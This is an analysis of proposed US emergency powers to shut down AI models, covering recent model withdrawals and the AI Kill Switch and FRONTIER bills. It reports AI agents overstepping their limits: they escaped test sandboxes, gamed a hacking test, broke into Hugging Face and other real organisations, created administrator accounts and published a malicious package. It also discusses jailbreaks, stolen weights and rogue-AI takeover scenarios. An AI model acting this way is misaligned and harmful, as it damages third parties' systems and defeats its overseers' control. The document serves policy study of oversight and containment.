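| Another model | Works if it is good enough | Works if it is good enough | Works if it is good enough |

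Fable 5 went through both kinds of cutoff, regional and worldwide, within a week. Anthropic never offered it in China, but people there were soon posting their impressions of it on social media, as WIRED reported in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. When Anthropic disabled the model worldwide on 12 June, users in China with VPNs and false accounts lost access along with everyone else. After that, a reseller could have kept selling "Fable 5" only by passing off another model under that name.

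A complete shutdown can still fail if the provider overlooks a route to the model or if someone has stolen the weights. It also becomes easier to evade once the provider lets some customers back in. After Lutnick cleared more than 100 institutions to use Mythos 5 again, an attacker could again try to borrow or steal an employee's account. The risk was probably smaller than with a country block, because Anthropic can watch a hundred known organisations much more closely than hundreds of millions of individual users. But each organisation officials add to such a list gives an attacker more accounts to try.

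## Which AI emergencies could an order stop?

An order to a provider can stop a danger only if the danger depends on machines that the provider controls. Criminals who send requests to a hosted model need those machines, but people who run a downloaded copy don't.

| Emergency | What an order to the provider stops | What continues | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse a hosted model | Their requests to that model | Attacks with other models | Police, cloud companies |
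| Someone finds a jailbreak | Use of the jailbreak on that model | Use of the same method on other models | Other providers |
| A hosted agent acts against instructions | Further steps by the agent | Anything it has already set running | Its user and the owners of affected systems |
| A model does harm in its developer's tests | Nothing, unless the order covers internal use | The tests | Victims, network operators |
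| Someone steals the weights | Only the provider's own service | The thief's copy | Cloud companies, police, foreign governments |
| An open-weight model proves dangerous | The developer's own downloads and hosted service | Every copy that people already have | Download sites, hosting companies, foreign governments |

### Criminals using a hosted model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a spying campaign that Anthropic linked to Russia and data thefts by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. The hackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Fable or Mythos models, so a government trying to stop them by withdrawing models would have had to withdraw most of Anthropic's products. Closing the hackers' accounts does far less harm to other customers.

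A provider cannot always tell which accounts belong to attackers, because requests sent with a stolen access key appear to come from a legitimate customer. One of the thieves used such a key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. An order might be justified if the provider can't find the attackers or refuses to act, but it could easily come too late. In one case the thieves went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

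Attackers who lose one model can also switch to another. Anthropic notes that anyone can download programs, such as PentAGI, that coordinate AI agents through each stage of an attack. Other companies can cut off parts of an operation that Anthropic cannot. One thief rented ten machines from Amazon to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, and sent the results to a Telegram group. Amazon could shut down the machines, and Telegram could close the group.

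### A newly found jailbreak

The case for a full withdrawal is strongest when someone finds a serious jailbreak. Only the provider runs the model, it can often repair the safeguard, and nobody can use the jailbreak on that model while it is offline. But the same method may work on other companies' models, and attackers can switch to any that stay online. Officials would need to test the method on all the leading models before deciding which withdrawals to order.

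The provider could instead keep the model online and block all cybersecurity requests until it has repaired the safeguard, but this could hurt the victims of an attack. When Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models, investigated a break-in in July, it sent the attacker's commands to leading hosted models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. An order to tighten safeguards during an attack should therefore exempt the people responding to the attack.

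### A hosted agent acting against instructions

Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI models during its cybersecurity tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

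Withdrawing the model normally stops the agent, but its earlier actions may continue to cause harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. Even if Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5 immediately after the upload, other people's computers could still have installed the package.

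An order that names only one model may not stop the agent, because its software may switch to another. The user would also have to shut down the agent's account and cancel any passwords and access keys it holds.

A worldwide withdrawal would be excessive if one customer's agent misbehaved, but might be reasonable if the same fault appeared in many customers' agents at once. Anthropic thinks the behaviour it saw in its tests is unlikely in ordinary use, where people are not telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that Fable 5's safety classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely.

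A company can respond to a misbehaving agent much faster than a government can. Axios reports that OpenAI has announced a system in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by agents. Under this system, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

### Models under test

The Hugging Face break-in came from an OpenAI test of how well several models could hack with some of their safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report says that a research model used by only a few staff did most of the damage, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The models were supposed to have no access to the public internet, but on 8 July they got online through a previously unknown software flaw. They then looked for ways to cheat on the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its servers.

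An order to stop serving customers would have changed nothing, because the research model had no customers. Officials also would not have known which company to send an order to. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its systems and announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI discovered its models' role only on 20 July, after a separate security alert. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior American officials also found they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

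OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity by agents in the research network, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. It blocked the methods they had used and resumed testing two days later. A government order could have prevented the break-in only if officials had learned of these warnings and understood them better than OpenAI did.

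OpenAI also needed time to shut down every copy of the research model. It began stopping the test within hours of the alert on 19 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models. On 29 July they found and shut down one more saved version. Staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Anthropic, by comparison, had closed Fable 5 to its customers in under five hours. A company may know all the routes to its commercial products but have a much poorer record of its research copies.

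OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Each attack lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so all four were over long before anyone could have ordered a stop.

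An order to stop a dangerous test would have to tell the developer to stop running the model internally, disconnect the test machines from the internet and lock up the weights. If the developer did not comply, a network operator could cut the connection. The June order required none of these steps, and Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep testing Mythos 5. Several companies have agreed to show the government new models before release, but DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that this arrangement is voluntary and would not stop a model in testing. The House bill on AI shutdowns also exempts testing.

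This gap in the law is unfortunate because shutting down an internal model does little harm to the public. OpenAI delayed some of its training runs after the break-in, but its customers kept their service.

An emergency order would rely on the developer's ability to contain the model. ZURB reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies' containment plans, and that OpenAI's scored highest, with three out of five. The grades cover only what the companies have published, and a lawyer quoted in the same report said that a company that breaks a very specific promise could face a claim of deceptive marketing.

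### Stronger models in internal use

Developers also use unreleased models for everyday work. In August, Anthropic disclosed one called "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agent tasks and data generation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it trains many exploratory models that it does not intend to release.

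The gap between public and internal models may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal models at both companies as far more powerful than any the companies had released. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group or stop training more powerful models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

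If the companies keep their strongest models internal, an order that only cuts off customers won't stop those models from writing code, running experiments and operating agents inside the company. To act against them, officials would need to know which models exist, what they are doing and where the company keeps the weights. Both companies have voluntarily slowed or paused some training and releases, but neither has stopped developing new models (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

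### Stolen weights

Withdrawing a model after someone has stolen its weights cuts off customers but does not stop the thief from running a copy. The provider can still help by closing the route the thief used and telling investigators how to recognise the model.

The thief's main difficulty is computing power, because the largest models need many advanced chips, which most criminals would have to rent. Cloud companies could look for the stolen model on their machines and shut it down, and police could seize machines they can locate. Neither step would help much if a foreign intelligence agency ran the model in its own data centre.

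In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. Governments could then disable a stolen model by refusing to license the chips it ran on. Axios notes that existing versions of the licensing mechanism would need better protection against tampering and that countries would have to agree to build it into all the most advanced chips. Older chips without it would still work.

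Weights are much easier to protect before a theft. After the July break-in, OpenAI encrypted the research model and moved its saved versions into restricted storage. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues urged governments to strengthen the security of model weights.

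### A model that spreads by itself

A model could in principle copy its own weights to other computers. There might then be no thief to arrest and no single company that could shut down all the copies. Anthropic found no sign of such copying in the three incidents it reported in July.

Somani and colleagues studied "loss of control", in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. They found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and warned that containment might fail if the AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, where a shutdown order is useless, he recommends investing beforehand in making society harder for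 an AI to attack.

For RAND, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He examined three options:

- **Electromagnetic pulses.** The United States could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground. Strong pulses over the whole American mainland would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Many data centres might survive because their walls would weaken the pulse. The explosions could cripple power grids, and other countries might mistake them for a nuclear attack and retaliate.
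- **An internet shutdown.** Nine of the 12 organisations that run the internet's central address directory are American. If all 12 switched it off, most attempts to look up a website's address would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could store the addresses it needed. The government could also try to stop the main network operators from carrying traffic, but many are abroad. Physically disconnecting the whole internet would be impossible in the time available. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services, and it would slow the AI's spread without removing it.
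- **Other AI systems.** Specialised programs could compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt down and delete its copies. Vermeer thought this relatively more likely to work, but nobody has built such programs for this purpose, and people could lose control of them too.

Vermeer concluded that none of these options was likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries in advance. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but thought they would probably be better where officials could identify specific targets. An order to a provider or cloud company is another such measure, and could work while the copies are few and officials know where they are.

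### A dangerous open-weight model

Published weights are ordinary computer files that people can copy and share. The developer usually has no list of who has copies and no way to disable them remotely. Users can also change the weights, compress them and publish the result under another name. The developer could withdraw the licence, but this would deter only people who are unwilling to use the model without one.

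In March 2023, shortly after Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people went on sharing and adapting them. Everyone who downloads a file from such a network can also supply it to others, so removing one copy leaves the rest available.

Removing a model from the main sites still reduces the number of people who get it later. Suppose 10,000 people have already downloaded it and another 90,000 would do so over the next year. If removal deters 80% of those 90,000, then 28,000 people will have the model after a year instead of 100,000. This may prevent much casual misuse, but it won't stop a criminal who already has a copy, and someone determined to get the model later will probably find it elsewhere.

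Many people also use open-weight models through companies that host them. A government can order those companies to stop, which cuts off customers who can't afford the hardware to run the models themselves. But the government has to contact every host in its territory, and services abroad can continue unless other governments act too.

These measures would also affect defenders. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model when hosted ones blocked its investigation. If a government had banned that model, a law-abiding victim would have deleted it, but criminals could have kept using it.

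OpenAI predicted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that open models would soon match the abilities its own models had shown in the break-in. Since most of the best open-weight models come from China, the US government would need China's help to stop their official release. It would have at least some basis for asking, because *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But if China took months to agree, copies would already be all over the world, and governments could do more good by helping hospitals, banks and power companies repair the flaws the models could find.

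## What would the shutdown bills before Congress change?

The government can already cut off foreign users by letter, but no statute clearly lets an official order an American company to stop serving Americans. On 23 July 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would create that power. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department. Neither had become law by early December.

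### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others over the internet and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

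The revenue test is ambiguous because it counts income from "such technology". If that means a single model, no model could meet the test in the year of its launch, when an emergency order is most useful. If it means all of a company's large models together, Anthropic and OpenAI clearly qualify. The department would have to update the bill's definitions within 90 days of enactment and could settle the question then.

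Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures closely resemble those O'Brien and colleagues listed in 2023, and the bill uses their term, "deployment corrections".

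The government could order a company to act only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
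- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Officials could not act on a danger that has yet to cause an incident. The bill is therefore narrower than the power that Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described, which covered models that the government considers too dangerous.

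The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so one customer's misbehaving agent should not lead to a worldwide shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practical how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would have to verify this, such as by an audit or inspection.

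A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill gives customers no similar right. It also sets no expiry date for an order and does not say what a company must do to have it lifted.

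The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, in both cases after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company that earns $100 million a day might decide to pay a fifth of its revenue and keep its model running while it fights the order. The government could then ask a federal court to enforce the order.

### Would it have applied in June or July?

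Rep. Ted Lieu cited Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a reason for his bill, according to his office's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. But the bill would probably not have authorised the June order. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, and the bill excludes testing. Even if a criminal had found it first, Fable 5 would have been doing what its user asked, so it would be hard to argue that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. Officials could argue that Anthropic had never intended the model to help hackers, but nobody had died or reported large losses. Officials mainly feared that worse jailbreaks would follow, and the bill does not cover predicted harm.

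The July break-in at Hugging Face fits the bill's wording better, since OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that nobody at OpenAI had intended. But the agents were taking part in a hacking test, and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode happened within "structured testing". The government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled.

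The bill can be read to cover the research model that did most of the damage, even though OpenAI had not released it. The text defines a covered system by the cost of its computing power alone. The requirement to serve outside customers applies to the company, and OpenAI meets it with its other models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude this model.

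| Part of the definition | June jailbreak report | July breach |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | Yes | Yes |
| Covered system | Very probably | Disputable for the unreleased model |
| Outside testing | No | Disputable |
| Interference with a shutdown | No | No public evidence |
| 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | No | No deaths; officials would have to prove the damage |
| Concealment by the model | No | Possible, depending on OpenAI's records |
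| Unintended goal | Probably not | Yes |
| Could the government issue an order? | Almost certainly not | Perhaps, but OpenAI could challenge it |

The bill's drafters may not have known about the July breach when they included the testing exemption, which looks odd in light of it. The version on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible for it. Congress could fix the exemption by limiting it to events that stay inside the test environment.

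The reporting deadline is also too long. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. OpenAI traced the break-in to its models on 20 July, so it could have waited until 4 August, by which time it had already shut the models down.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) wrote a broader bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Most of it concerns safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These orders have no revenue test, so they could apply to a start-up that has never sold anything.

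The Secretary could issue an order before any incident occurs. An order would require an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

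The government's forecast of worse jailbreaks fits this definition better than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, but officials would have had to connect the forecast to a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Anthropic would have replied that other models already gave anyone the same help. In July, OpenAI could not have relied on a testing exemption, because this definition has none, but officials would still have had to show a risk of harm on that scale.

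The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger left no time. The company could then request a hearing within 10 days, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the evidence and prove that it supported the order.

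A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings based on current facts. Every order would have to state what would end it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met those conditions or the danger passed. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a company's application to lift an order. An order could also be limited to particular users, purposes or missing safeguards. With this power, the Commerce Department could, for example, have suspended the use of Fable 5 for cybersecurity work in June, for both Americans and foreigners, until Anthropic had a better classifier.

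Under the bill, a company could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one, unless it claimed that the law or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. The 18-day order in June would therefore have ended before a judge could consider whether the evidence supported it. A claim that officials had used a valid law to punish a critic might also have to wait for a final order.

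Section 8 would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use an export-control letter for that purpose. They could still try citing another reason, such as the risk of foreign military use, and a judge would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real reason. The clause would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act where both covered the same danger, unless Congress added a cross-reference.

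The FRONTIER Act is better at bringing dangers to the government's attention. Companies would have to report any loss of control over a large model, however little harm it caused. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that independent auditors of the largest developers would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. A new under secretary would receive the reports and advise on emergency orders. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* warns that the bill gives the under secretary's office many duties but says little about how to set it up.

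### Senator Kennedy's bill and the executive order

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, but would leave control of the switch with the companies, not the government. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such a broad rule could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because another study would cause delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

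Kennedy's bill would not have changed the outcome in June, when Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 but did not think it should. The bill might help with a developer that has lost track of copies of its model. But Kennedy described it as a rule for models that companies sell, so it may not cover OpenAI's research model, which was not for sale.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is milder still. It directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary programme for developers of the most capable models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners, and that officials would help choose those partners. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity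 and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order does not define the "covered frontier models" the programme covers and gives agencies 60 days to work out the details. Mondaq reports that the order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The executive order says that its section on new models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Lutnick used a different law to require a licence for two models. The order gives officials a way to find problems before release, but officials must still rely on persuasion or older powers if a developer declines to fix a problem.

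### Emergency orders for aircraft and consumer products

American aviation law has long let the government act first and check the evidence later. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately suspend an airline's or pilot's certificate if it finds a safety emergency. The holder has 48 hours to dispute the emergency, and a decision must follow within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act would set the same deadlines, but in aviation a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, makes the decision and can pause the order. The board must also decide the full appeal within 60 days.

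The FAA can ground a whole type of aircraft too. It grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked a second fatal crash to an earlier one. The grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing changed the software and the FAA approved new pilot training. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft. Each could return to service once it passed an inspection, and the first were flying again within three weeks.

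Consumer-product law gives officials less freedom. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must go to a federal judge to act against an "imminently hazardous" product. It can order a recall itself only after offering a hearing, so most recalls are voluntary agreements with the manufacturer.

| Law or bill | What officials must show | Who reviews the order | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation certificates | An emergency that threatens air safety | A separate board, within 5 days of a request | A successful appeal or meeting the FAA's conditions |
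| Hazardous consumer products | An imminent and unreasonable risk of death or serious injury | A judge decides whether to issue it | The court's decision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | The Secretary who issued it, within 5 days; then the D.C. Circuit, with no deadline | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department, within 30 days of a request; a court only after a final order | Expiry, or meeting the conditions in the order |

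The FRONTIER Act is closer to aviation law in its conditions for returning a model to service, while the AI Kill Switch Act is closer in its speed of review. Neither bill provides for a quick decision by someone outside the department that issued the order. Congress could add one by copying the aviation rule, but the reviewers would need experts who could judge a jailbreak within five days. They would also have much less evidence to check if the order were based on a forecast, whereas aviation investigators can examine wreckage and flight data.

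### Objections and replies

Critics say the bills leave too much to officials. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would shut a system down, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control requires no minimum harm, so it could cover a coding agent that deletes the wrong folder, if that counts as pursuing an unintended goal. The proportionality rule should prevent a drastic response, but it would still allow an investigation or a smaller order. The FRONTIER Act avoids trivial cases by setting a very high threshold for harm, but it might exclude an attack that closes several hospitals and costs $300 million.

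The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* warns that attackers could seize a shutdown mechanism. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The comparison is weak for hosted models, because the bill would leave companies in control of the switch and give the government no access to it. Companies can already turn off their own models, as Anthropic did in June. A forged government order seems a more realistic danger, since staff would be under pressure to obey within hours. Companies and CISA would need a reliable way to confirm that an order was real.

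The same article's stronger point is that an order could interrupt essential services if banks, power companies and water systems depend on AI agents. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, as its title suggests. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider this risk, and whether to require backup systems, when it writes its rules. However, it does not explicitly require the Secretary to check for working backups before issuing an order. Adding that requirement, with an exception for extreme emergencies, would answer much of the objection.

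CyberScoop's article also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American agents if American companies must be able to shut them down. But the June order already showed that Washington could cut foreign governments off without such a law. Clear limits on shutdown orders might make American services somewhat more dependable, although neither bill gives foreign customers a way to challenge an order.

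Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, thinks lawmakers are worrying about the wrong problem. He argues that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and he prefers mandatory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Supporters of the bills reply that no law currently guarantees that a company can shut its system down. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). The July breach supports both sides, since OpenAI's staff could shut the models down but at first missed one saved version.

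Officials could also use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes punishment a credible risk. The AI Kill Switch Act requires consultation with two other officials, but both work for the same president. The FRONTIER Act offers better protection, because final orders would be public apart from redactions and Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. These rules would do less to reveal favouritism, since the Secretary wouldn't have to explain a decision to leave a model online.

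Despite what happened in June, Dario Amodei has called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of dangerous models, with safeguards on its use. Giella reports that Amodei also published an essay saying AI was outpacing existing safety measures. Sam Altman endorsed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Such evaluators could give officials better evidence before an order and give a court independent findings to compare with the government's account.

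### Where the proposals stood after the elections

In mid-September Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or on two others, including one by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Congress had almost run out of time to pass anything before the November elections.

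The Democrats then won both the House and the Senate. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then. Kennedy's bill had made no reported progress since Paul blocked it. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, although Lieu wanted the outgoing Congress to pass it. He will have more influence in January as chair of the House Democratic Caucus. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu said on 1 December he would also release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of the year.

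The FRONTIER Act is still being revised and has not had a vote. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked in August for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models. The original bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter rules. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from going further. The full text of the revised version had not appeared by the end of November, so it is unclear whether the emergency powers will change.

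The executive order did not depend on the elections and lasts until a president revokes it. Trump could also veto a new bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him. Before the elections, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost their majority. Both House bills have Republican sponsors, which may help, but a Republican senator blocked Kennedy's much weaker bill.
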